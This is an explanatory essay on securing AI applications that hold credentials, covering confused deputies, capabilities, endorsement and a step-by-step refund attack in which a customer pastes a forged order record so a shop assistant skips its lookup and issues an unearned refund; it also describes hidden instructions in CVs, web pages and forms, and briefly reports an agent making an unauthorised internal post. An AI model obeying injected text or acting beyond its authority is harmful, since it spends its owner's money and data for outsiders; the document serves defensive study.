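# Security of AI applications: keeping adversaries from using the system's credentials and data access

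## What security means for an AI application

An AI application is software in which a language model reads text and proposes actions that ordinary program code then carries out. Shops use such applications to answer customers, offices use them to sort mail, and programmers use them to work on whole code repositories. The applications need access that most of the people who write to them lack, such as access to a payment account, a customer database or a mailbox. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. AI applications make that control harder because someone with no access can write text that, once the model reads it, leads the application to act with someone else's access.

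### One request, from the chat window to the payment service

Take an online shop with a support assistant on its website. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. If all goes smoothly, the following happens:

1. The application's code combines the customer's text with the shop's own instructions and a list of tools that the model can request, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. It sends all of this to the model.
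2. The model returns a *tool call*, a structured request with a function name and argument values. Here it might contain the name of the refund function, an order number and the sum of $40.
3. The code reads the tool call, builds a request to the payment service and attaches the shop's secret key.
4. The payment service checks the key, checks that there is a charge to refund, and returns the money.
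5. The code passes the result back to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

This arrangement is standard. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same loop and includes issuing refunds for a lost order as an example of what a tool might do. The model produces text, and the shop's code carries out every action. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that the code runs the tool without notifying the user.

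The secret key in step 3 is a *credential*, meaning a key, token or password that a service accepts as proof that a caller may act. *Restricted API keys*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, warns that any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can do anything in that account, including issue refunds. The model doesn't need the key. In the flow above, the key stays in the shop's code and never enters the text that the model reads.

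Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by the company's model, Claude, ran in the same container as the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment. In the replacement design, when Claude calls an outside tool, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so neither Claude nor the program that runs it handles the credential.

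None of this affects step 2. Even a model that has never seen the key controls how the shop uses it. The model's output determines which function runs, on which order and for what amount, and the code then attaches the key to the resulting request.

The payment service can do little about this. It performs *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation*, which decides whether that party may do the particular thing requested. But it authenticates the shop, not the customer. The shop is the *principal*, the person, organisation or program that holds the permissions, and the customer in the chat has no identity at the payment service. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, refunds go back to the card that originally paid and cannot total more than the charge, so nobody can use this route to send the shop's money to a stranger's card. However, a buyer whose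 lamp arrived in perfect order can still recover its price if they can get the model to propose a refund.

### Assets, adversaries and trust boundaries

An *asset* is something whose disclosure, alteration, loss or unauthorised use would harm its owner. The shop's assets include its money, its order records and the secret key. An *adversary* is a party that deliberately tries to harm an asset. A useful description of an adversary covers its goal and what it can control. A buyer who wants an unearned refund controls the chat text and any photograph or invoice the chat accepts. A rival seller may control only a few product reviews. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in shared systems was that the intruder may be an "otherwise legitimate user". The buyer is such a user, with a real account and a real order.

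*Authority* is the set of actions that a person or program can bring about. The buyer has no authority of their own over the shop's payment account, but the assistant can use its key to issue any refund the key permits. The buyer is interested in the assistant only because it has this authority.

A *trust boundary* lies wherever data passes between components with different identities, permissions, operators or assumptions about earlier checks. This definition follows AI Engineer's *AI Security*, an overview for developers. The shop has an obvious trust boundary between the chat window and the application, and another between the application and the payment service. Developers can easily miss a third, between the model and the code that executes its tool calls, because both belong to the shop and the model's output can look like the application's own. That output depends on everything the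 model has read, including the buyer's text, so the code receives a request that an outsider helped to write.

*Prompt injection* is text that an adversary uses to make a model depart from the application's task. It is *direct* if the adversary is the user and types it in the chat. It is *indirect* if the text is in material that the model reads while serving somebody else, such as a review, an attached document or a web page. Both work because a model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as a single stream of text. Markers separate the parts, but Rescorla notes that they are not enough to keep the model from confusing them. Rescorla cites a 2025 case in which 18 academic preprints were found to contain hidden text asking for a positive review. A reviewer who gave such a paper to a model would have made a legitimate request, which is why AI Engineer considers indirect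 injection easier to overlook.

A false story about a broken lamp gives the model wrong information but doesn't change its task, so it isn't prompt injection. The lie may still produce a refund, so a shop that looks only for injected instructions will miss other ways an adversary can use text.

Security engineers usually classify harm to assets as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. These correspond to the three violations in Saltzer and Schroeder: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use. Confidentiality fails if the assistant gives one customer another customer's home address. Integrity fails if a stranger gets it to change the delivery address on somebody's order. Availability fails if a script floods the chat with long requests until the shop's model budget runs out and real customers get no answer.

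The unearned refund does not fit this scheme neatly. The shop's ledger stays accurate, since it records a refund that took place. The harm is that someone benefited from the shop's authority with no right to it. AI Engineer therefore lists delegated authority as a concern alongside the three classical objectives. For the same reason, a definition of an asset has to cover unauthorised use.

### What a security claim has to state

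"The assistant is secure" is not something anyone could test. A testable claim names an adversary, states what that adversary controls, and rules out a particular effect on a particular asset. For example:

*A customer who controls only the text of their own chat cannot cause a refund on an order that another customer placed.*

A small change to any part of a true claim can make it false. If the customer can also upload invoices, the application has a new path to protect. If the adversary is a supplier who edits the product descriptions that the model reads, the claim does not cover them. If the effect is a refund on the customer's own, undamaged lamp, comparing the order's owner with the logged-in customer does not help, because the two match. A *threat model* describes the possible attackers, their abilities and their aims. AI Engineer's list of what it should contain also includes the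 entry point and existing controls.

The word "cannot" makes the claim hard to prove. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", because proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. A thousand test chats without a wrongful refund do not prove that the next chat won't produce one.

A program's structure can make part of a security claim true. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function the model calls should have no parameter for the order number, and the code should supply the number. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also helps security, because no text in the chat can then change which order the refund concerns. This design doesn't establish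 whether the refund is due or whether the menu offered only the customer's own orders.

### Stolen credentials and borrowed ones

An adversary who wants to exercise the shop's authority can steal the credential, or can get its rightful holder to use it.

In August 2025, unidentified hackers used access tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy large amounts of data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and customer records. Salesloft's product Drift, which powers AI chatbots on many corporate websites, was connected to those accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) gives the timeline. The copying began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but it did not indicate that any had already been stolen.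 Google's threat researchers described the theft on 26 August. CyberScoop reported that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Google also said that the incident involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. The tokens were genuine, and the hackers did not need the chatbot once they had them.

An adversary can borrow a credential without ever obtaining it, because the application holds the key and uses it on the adversary's behalf. The application is then a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its authority for the wrong party. The usual remedies for theft do little here. If a shop revokes its key and installs a new one, its assistant will misuse the new key in the same way. Storing the key in a vault keeps it secret, but the proxy still attaches it to every request, including those made for the adversary. The misuse is also hard to spot in the payment service's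 records, which show a well-formed request sent from the shop's own server with the shop's own key.

Theft is worse in one respect, because the thief can do everything the credential allows, from any machine and at any hour. Anthropic notes that an attacker with stolen tokens can start unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. An attacker who borrows the credential through the application can reach only what its tools expose and what the model will propose. Narrowing the credential's permissions limits the damage in both cases. Stripe offers restricted keys that carry only selected permissions, and according to Stripe's *API keys*, a shop can tag such a key as belonging to an autonomous agent that processes refunds or manages subscriptions. But a key for processing refunds has to permit refunds, so restricting the key does not alone prevent a refund that isn't owed.

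### Security, safety and reliability

A company can also lose money through its chatbot when no one is attacking it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the policy does not apply once travel is complete. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, six days after buying the first, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

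The dispute ended in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

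Moffatt asked an honest question and believed the answer, so there was no attack. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the case does not establish that a language model was at fault. The wrong answer was a failure of *reliability*, the consistent performance of an intended function. Because it led to a loss that nobody intended, it was also a failure of *safety*.

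Someone could instead discover which phrasing draws the same promise out of a chatbot, use it deliberately, save a screenshot and demand the money. The chatbot's words and the amount could be identical to those in Moffatt's case, but this is a security failure because someone is deliberately using the chatbot against its owner. Such a claimant would probably fare worse before a tribunal, since Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on the answer. If the chatbot can only talk, a person still has to decide whether to pay. If it has a refund tool, the money can go out before anyone has considered whether the claimant acted in good faith.

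An adversary also changes what one has to measure. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that the assistant issues a wrongful refund after reading text *t*, then reliability depends on the average of *p*(*t*) over the texts that ordinary customers send, while security depends on its largest value over all the texts the adversary can send. If one ordinary chat in ten thousand goes wrong, the average is 0.0001, and a shop might reasonably absorb the cost. But the same assistant may have some text for which *p*(*t*) is 0.9, and an adversary who finds that text will keep sending it.

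*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message sent between two computers. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to detect errors caused by random noise. An attacker can get past this check by altering the message and computing a new checksum to match. To protect against the attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key shared with the receiver.

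### Asset, adversary and vulnerability

Lin and colleagues use intent to distinguish AI safety from AI security. AI safety means avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty in inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security means remaining resilient against intentional attacks, so that the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. They define a security problem as involving an asset, an adversary and a *vulnerability*, which is an exploitable weakness in the system's design, implementation, data handling or operating environment. The Air Canada case involved an asset and a weakness but no adversary, so it was not a security problem under this definition.

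The shop's asset and adversary are easy to name, but its vulnerability is harder to identify. It can be described as a flaw in the model, which departs from its task after reading certain text, or in the code, which executes any well-formed refund call whether or not the refund is due. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different repairs. Someone who blames the model will train it further or filter what it reads, while someone who blames the code will add a check before the payment, which still works when the model fails.

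### Where the line blurs

There are two good reasons to doubt that intent separates safety problems from security problems in real cases. First, the same weakness can cause both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that trusts its input too readily has what they call a safety flaw, and that prompt injection exploits it. Rescorla also draws the line at whether any party is malicious, but calls it somewhat blurry and traces both kinds of problem to the unpredictability of models. Second, legitimate users also learn to push models, because models sometimes refuse innocuous requests. A customer with a genuine claim, wrongly turned away by the assistant, might try again with an invented story about losing their job. Whether this customer counts as an adversary depends on facts that are not in the text.

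The other reason is that an application may harm its owner without any outsider being involved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", in which an agent's subtly wrong goals come from its training rather than from an external adversary. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) leave intent out of their basic definition. An agent causes owner-harm when its actions contribute to leaving the world in a state that serves the owner's interests less well than before. They treat harm involving manipulation by an adversary as a subtype. One of their incidents involved an agent at Meta that made an unauthorised post on an internal forum in March 2026 and exposed operational data for two hours.

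Zhang and Jiang also file the Air Canada case under this heading, as "unauthorized autonomy", because, they say, the chatbot committed the airline to refund terms. That goes further than the decision, which awarded damages for careless misinformation and did not enforce any agreement. Their definition is also so broad that it puts a software bug, a customer's trick and a badly trained model in one category, though a tester would look for each in a different way.

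Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, uses an older formal definition of security that also doesn't depend on motive. A security policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. For Singhal, a model that has "gone rogue" has entered a state that people classed as unauthorised, and the same behaviour may be a breach under one policy and permitted under another.

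These objections count against a definition that requires a human attacker, but much less against a claim in the adversary-and-asset form, because a designer can treat the model itself as the adversary: *the model, controlling every tool call that it emits, cannot cause a refund larger than the price of an order that the logged-in customer placed.* This claim makes no assumption about why a bad call appears, so it covers injected text, ordinary mistakes and a goal that training got wrong. It also implies the corresponding, weaker claim about a customer who acts through the chat, because whatever the customer types can reach the payment service only as a tool call, and the claim covers every tool call.

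Rescorla reports that current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that the vast majority of work on protecting host systems from agents that an attacker has hijacked would also help if a model began to behave as an attacker with nobody directing it.

The reply works for actions, which code can check, but much less well for words, such as the statement through which Air Canada's chatbot caused harm. A claim of this kind also doesn't establish whether the owner's policy is a good one. Singhal insists that current societal values set the standard for safety, while the owner of a policy sets the standard for security. A shop's payment account may be very secure even if its assistant refuses every refund, including those the law requires. Intent remains useful for narrower purposes.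 A shop needs some idea of intent to decide whether to correct its instructions or close a customer's account, and a tester needs it to decide whether to sample ordinary chats or search for the worst possible one.

### Three principles from 1975

A safeguard that has to hold whatever the model proposes must sit outside the model. The rules for building such safeguards are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote theirs for computers that many people shared. One of their examples is an airline whose reservation agents may book and cancel seats for passengers they can name but may not print the full passenger list. AI Engineer uses three of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles as the foundation for securing AI applications.

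*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses anything the rules don't permit. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people soon notice a wrongful refusal, because somebody complains, but may not notice a wrongful permission.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. For the shop, this means checking that each refund call is authorized for the actual order and amount, not just that it has the right format.

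*Least privilege* means that every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires, so an assistant that only answers questions about deliveries should have no key that can issue refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder justified this rule primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and secondarily because it makes improper use less likely.

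## The confused deputy: a program that uses its authority for the wrong party

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but the program can still use that authority for the wrong party. The standard example dates from the 1970s and involves a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Norm Hardy published it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and called it a "nearly true story" because he had changed some inessential details.

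### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare sold time on computers that many customers shared. A customer could run the Fortran compiler, which sat in a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the language people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX. The company's billing information was in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. Then the following happened:

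1. A customer who had come to know the name of the billing file ran the compiler and gave that name for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

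The customer had no permission to write to BILL and never gained any. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant harm.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write output outside the user's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

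Least privilege would not have been enough either. If Tymshare had replaced the licence with permission to write only to STAT, the billing file would have survived, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who propose other solutions that STAT needs protection too.

The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when somebody later granted the licence. Nobody could have noticed without checking every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The rules for opening files also kept growing, reaching fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down, because each new permission opened holes in previously secure programs and each new restriction broke legitimate ones.

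He explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It ran with the permissions of the customer who started it, and the licence added some of Tymshare's. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply to each write.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then try to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed permissions, so the staff had to keep extending the mechanism with no obvious general rule to follow.

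### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines *ambient authority* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program indicating which permission it relies on. If a program cannot identify its authorities, it cannot keep track of what each one is for.

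The shop's assistant also runs on ambient authority, since the code attaches the same key to every refund call. If the model fills in the order number, that number is like the file name BILL. Anyone can type it, and typing it is no evidence of permission to act on the order.

Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each customer would supply a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, without needing file names. A customer who may not write to BILL has no capability for it, and so can't give one to the compiler. The programmers therefore don't have to foresee which file names will become sensitive or make the compiler check for them.

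This works only if programs cannot forge capabilities. In most capability systems, the operating system or the language runtime therefore keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so that a program cannot create one by writing the right characters.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties that help prevent this problem. The weaker one is the absence of ambient authority, which means that a program must choose which permission to use before it accesses a resource. The compiler could then keep its own permission to write to the billing file separate from the permission the customer supplied, and label each with its purpose. But a program that tries all its permissions until one works can still be fooled. The stronger property is "no designation without authority", which means that nobody can point a program at a resource without also passing on the permission to use it. Access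 control lists, which store the permitted users alongside each resource, cannot have this property, because users have to refer to a resource by a name that is separate from the permission to use it.

The "myths" in the paper's title are three beliefs about capabilities, some of which had put people off using them. One is that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent because both record the same table of who may do what. But the two kinds of system have different rules for changing that table. Another is that capabilities inevitably spread, but in the systems the paper defends, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has one that lets her contact him. The third is that nobody can take access back. Alice can do this by giving Bob a capability for a forwarder, which relays his requests to the real resource, and later turning the forwarder off.

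The paper also warns that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it.

### A definition based on permissions

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, apply Hardy's idea to agents built on language models. Let *R* be the set of permissions, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access or influence *b*. When an agent accesses a target during a task that a logged-in user started, it is a confused deputy if

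(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, so it runs the query. The billing file case follows the same pattern.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) adds the condition that the user must send the deputy a request and the deputy must use the privilege because of that request. Without this condition, an agent that read the personnel database for its own administrative reasons while the employee was logged in would count as confused.

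Both versions depend heavily on what counts as a permission. The compiler writes to STAT when a customer runs it, even though the customer is not allowed to write to it. If *R* lists only what each party may open directly, this intended behaviour looks like an attack. So does every honest refund, because the shop's customers have no permissions at the payment service. Gallo avoids the problem by letting a person's privileges include operations they are entitled to *cause*, as well as those they may perform. A customer is then entitled to cause a refund if their lamp is broken, but not if it is intact. This is the right result, but someone has to establish the entitlement before the definition can be used.

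The permission condition also misses cases in which the user has permission. In an example from Siu and colleagues themselves, a user asks a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains text telling it to pay with a particular card. Both the user and the agent are allowed to use that card, so the case doesn't meet the condition for a confused deputy, even though text on a website determined how the user's money was spent.

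Siu and colleagues treat this as a failure of a separate property, *source authorisation*, which requires that instructions come from authenticated sources. But people want a cooking assistant to follow some instructions on a recipe page, such as the oven temperature, so the combined formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task. Siu and colleagues judge that paying with the named card does serve the task, so the source check passes an action that they present as a violation. Their definition of indirect prompt injection has the same gap, since it requires an action that does *not* serve the task.

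In a similar case from *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a user asks an agent to submit a contact form with the user's name and a message. The page looks ordinary, but a hidden field sets the recipient to an attacker's address. The agent fills in the visible fields and submits the form, which sends the message to the attacker. The paper calls this agent a confused deputy even though the user's own permissions did not prevent the message from being sent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term just as broadly, for an agent with legitimate authority that injected content redirects toward an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

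One way to reconcile the two uses is to put the page's author in the user's place. The recipe site has no authority over the card, but the agent does, and the agent acts on the site's text, so the permission condition holds. But applying the condition this way requires knowing whose text led to the action, which a list of permissions does not record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to read it and strangers can put text in it.

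### A definition based on influence

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) models programs in which trusted code and an adversary's code run one after another and share memory. Every memory location has an owner, and code may write only to locations that its rank permits. The adversary wants to alter certain protected locations.

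Take a program with a gap where the adversary's code goes. It is free of confused deputy attacks if, whatever code *c* the adversary puts there, at least one of these conditions holds for every protected location *r* at the end of the run:

1. *No adversary control.* If the adversary had used any other code *c*′, *r* would have ended with the same value.
2. *Direct adversary write.* Some code running with only the adversary's authority could have put that value in *r*.

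If the first condition holds, nothing the adversary did affected *r*, and if the second holds, the adversary did not need a deputy. A customer who changes their own delivery address through the shop's chat controls what the record contains, but could have made the same change on their account page, so only the second condition is met. If the customer changes a stranger's address instead, neither condition is met.

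The definition covers a narrower set of harms than the permission condition. It covers only writing, so it excludes the salary query, and it compares only runs that finish, so crashing the deputy does not count as this attack. It also assumes that the same code always gives the same result. A language model can respond differently to the same text, so applying the definition to an AI application would require comparing the probabilities of each outcome.

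Three of their examples show what the definition catches.

In the compiler example, the caller leaves a source program in one shared location and a reference to the output location in another. The trusted compiler reads both and writes the compiled program to the output location. If the caller supplies a reference to a protected location *r*, two source programs that compile differently leave different values in *r*, so the first condition fails. The second condition also fails because the caller has no authority to write to *r*.

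In the **value attack**, the trusted code copies the contents of a location that the adversary may write to into a protected location *r*. If the adversary writes 42, *r* ends up holding 42, so the adversary controls the value of *r* without ever mentioning it. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could represent an attack on a protected database through a web server that passes on what visitors type.

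**Implicit influence.** The trusted program reads a true-or-false setting that the adversary controls. It writes 41 to the protected location if the setting is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers come from the program, and the adversary only determines which one is written. This still fails both conditions.

The first kind of attack, in which the attacker chooses which program the trusted deputy calls, has also happened in practice. *A Language for Smart Contracts with Secure Control Flow (Technical Report)* (2024) describes one on Dexible, a token exchange run by programs on a blockchain. The attacker made Dexible call a token contract, which transferred the tokens because the request came from Dexible.

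### What capabilities do not stop

In the capability version of the model, code cannot obtain a write reference that it lacks the authority to use. The compiler's caller therefore cannot leave a reference to *r* in the shared location. It can only leave references to things it could have written to directly, which satisfies the second condition.

The same rule does not block the number 42 or the true-or-false setting, because both are ordinary data that the adversary is allowed to write. The trusted code already has the reference to *r* and is allowed to use it, so a capability check does not block that use. Rajani and colleagues call it *explicit designation* when the deputy gets the write capability for the target from the adversary, and *implicit designation* when the deputy already has the capability and the adversary influences how the deputy uses it.

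They prove that capabilities prevent every attack in their model if neither the trusted code (except parts its author has deliberately exempted) nor the initial memory contains a write capability for anything the adversary wants to alter. They also say that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A refund assistant that satisfied them could not issue refunds. Tracking every influence on a value, including influence through decisions, removes the need for these restrictions.

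An AI application that reads hostile text is in much the same position as the trusted code in the value attack and the implicit-influence example. The shop's assistant already has a refund tool. The buyer supplies only text, with no key and, if the code fills in the order number, no target. That text can affect the amount in the tool call, as in the value attack, and whether the model calls the refund tool at all, as in implicit influence. The hidden address in the contact form is also a value attack, because the user's agent could already submit the form and the page supplied the recipient.

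David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example closer to implicit influence in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter allows the model to approve or reject the CV, and the candidate's text determines which it does.

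In Rajani's example a programmer can point to the line where the setting affects the result, but a model has no such line because any part of what it reads may affect any part of what it writes. David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. Nothing inside a model separates data from instructions in this way. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that developers can reduce the risk but, unlike with classical deputies, cannot remove it.

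This claim is about the model, but an application also contains ordinary code. Rajani's first condition can hold for one field of a tool call, such as an order number that the code supplies, and fail for another. The decision to make the call is the hardest part to protect this way, because the shop uses the model to make that decision.

Rules about permissions also have trouble with such decisions. In a later paper, *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), Gallo considers systems in which authority can stay the same or shrink at each step from a request to its effect, but never grow. He proves that an effect can never use authority that the request lacked. But he also points out that this rule need not reject an action just because an untrusted party influenced its value or the decision to take it. If the shop authorizes every customer to cause refunds on their own orders, the rule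 stops a refund on a stranger's order but permits one on the buyer's undamaged lamp.

### Deputies that outsiders are meant to influence

Applied without exceptions, the influence definition would rule out many useful programs. An honest CV changes a recruiter's shortlist, and an honest complaint leads to a refund. In both cases, an outsider changes a record they could not have edited directly.

Rajani and colleagues encounter this problem in a fuller version of their compiler, which charges for its use. The compiler calculates the charge from the source program and writes it to a protected billing file. Customers may not write to that file, but they are supposed to influence its contents, since a larger program can cost more to compile. Rajani and colleagues therefore introduce *endorsement*, which lets a programmer mark a piece of trusted code as deliberately acting on somebody else's behalf.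 The definition then applies only to the stretches of program that contain no endorsed code. The billing step is endorsed, but the step that writes the compiled program is not, so a customer who passes the billing file as the output file has still carried out an attack.

The definition exempts endorsed code completely. An endorsed billing function could charge nothing for any program that contained a certain comment and still satisfy the definition. Endorsing code therefore means accepting some outside influence, which the owner still has to limit by other means.

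*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) describes an attacker's remaining influence by the set of attacks that would lead to a given sequence of trusted events. A smaller set means a more powerful attacker. Suppose the shop refunds $40. If it refunds that amount whatever the customer types, the set contains every possible message, and the customer has no influence. If it refunds whatever sum the customer names, the set contains only the messages that name $40, and the customer controls the amount.

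Human organisations have long used deputies of this kind. A clerk at a refund desk gives the shop's money to people who have no authority over the till, based on what they say and show. The shop limits these refunds by asking for a receipt, refunding no more than the price paid and requiring a manager's approval for large sums. The Clark–Wilson model, a 1987 account of integrity in commercial computing, turns such practices into rules for software. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, only certain programs may change the specified data, and those programs must follow a rule for well-formed transactions. The system must also separate duties between people and log every program it runs, with the name of the user who authorised it.

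Recent designs for AI agents limit outside influence in several ways. In *Trident* (2026), an amount that a model extracts from an invoice stays marked as untrusted, but the payment rule accepts it if it is below a cap and the recipient is trusted. Someone who sends a false invoice can therefore choose the amount, up to the cap, but not who gets the money.

*PerMIT* (2026) lets a value from an untrusted source reach a sensitive action only after the user has confirmed that exact value. Each confirmation covers one value and one tool, so approving an address for a newsletter does not approve it for a bank transfer. The method suits an agent that works for the person who confirms. At the shop, the customer may be the adversary, so an employee would have to confirm instead.

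An attacker can manipulate a second model that is asked to approve the value, as *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) explains. For example, an agent looking for a Python package that prints coloured text might find a name in a forum post and ask a second model whether it is the right package. The post's author controls the supposed name and can make it a sentence that tells the second model to say yes. The paper requires endorsement to be *robust*, meaning that an attacker can make it fail but cannot get a value of the attacker's choice accepted. This is possible only if the task describes the value precisely enough to check it. A task such as "follow the instructions on screen" leaves everything to whoever wrote those instructions, so no endorsement is possible.

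An attacker may also try to influence whether the endorsement step runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, deals with this by labelling decisions as well as values. If untrusted data caused the program to reach an endorsement step, the step's output is still untrusted.

A shop can meet these requirements for some parts of a refund. It can take the order, the price and the original payment card from its own records, and it can cap the amount. But it has no record of whether the lamp was broken when the customer opened the box. It may have only the customer's word, and a dishonest customer can give whatever answer leads to payment. The shop can ask for a photograph or for the lamp itself, or it can decide how much it will pay on unverified claims.

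## The refund attack, step by step

A refund that depends only on the order date is a useful test case because the shop can look up that date, whereas it cannot look up whether a lamp arrived broken. The shop may still pay an adversary's refund even though it already has every fact it needs to refuse.

### The shop, the order and the adversaries

The shop refunds any purchase up to 30 days old. Order 1042, a floor lamp that cost £80, is 45 days old, so it doesn't qualify. The shop's assistant has two tools. One takes an order number and returns the order's date, price and status. The other takes an order, an amount and a destination, and issues the refund. The code attaches the shop's payment key to every refund call, and the key permits any refund. The 30-day rule appears only in the model's written instructions.

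The asset is the shop's money, which anyone who can direct the use of the key can spend.

In variant A, the adversary is the customer who bought the lamp. They control only the text of their own chat. The attack succeeds if the £80 goes back to their card.

In variant B, the adversary is an outsider who can send the shop a support ticket. An employee works through the tickets using an assistant that has the same two tools. The attack succeeds if money reaches an account that the adversary controls.

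The model attempts a refund when it proposes the tool call, but the refund is complete only when the payment service carries it out. A shop whose model often attempts wrongful refunds may still lose nothing if something stops the calls before they reach the payment service.

### Variant A: a forged record in the chat

The attack on the customer assistant goes as follows:

1. The customer asks for a refund on order 1042. The model looks up the order, finds that it is 45 days old and declines. The customer now knows the rule and has some idea of what an order record contains.
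2. The customer opens a new chat and asks again. This time the message includes text laid out like a result from the order system, with a date 12 days ago.
3. The code combines the message with the shop's instructions and sends everything to the model as one stream of text.
4. The model treats the forged record as the result of a lookup it has already made, so it doesn't make a real one. Twelve days is within the limit, and the model proposes a refund of £80 on order 1042 to the original card.
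5. The code finds the call well formed, attaches the key and sends the request.
6. The payment service finds an unrefunded payment of £80 and returns the money. The customer also keeps the lamp.

Every value in the final tool call is correct. The order belongs to this customer, the amount is what they paid, and the money goes to the card they used. A genuine 12-day-old order would lead to a call of the same form. The false date affected only the decision to make the call, and the call has no date field. This is an example of the implicit influence that Rajani and colleagues describe.

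The customer could have just claimed that the order was 12 days old. If the shop's instructions tell the model to check dates itself, the model has good reason to ignore that claim, because it plainly comes from the customer. The forged record hides where the date came from. It also makes the model skip a lookup that its task requires, which makes the record a prompt injection, unlike an invented story about a broken lamp.

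### Two demonstrations with forged results

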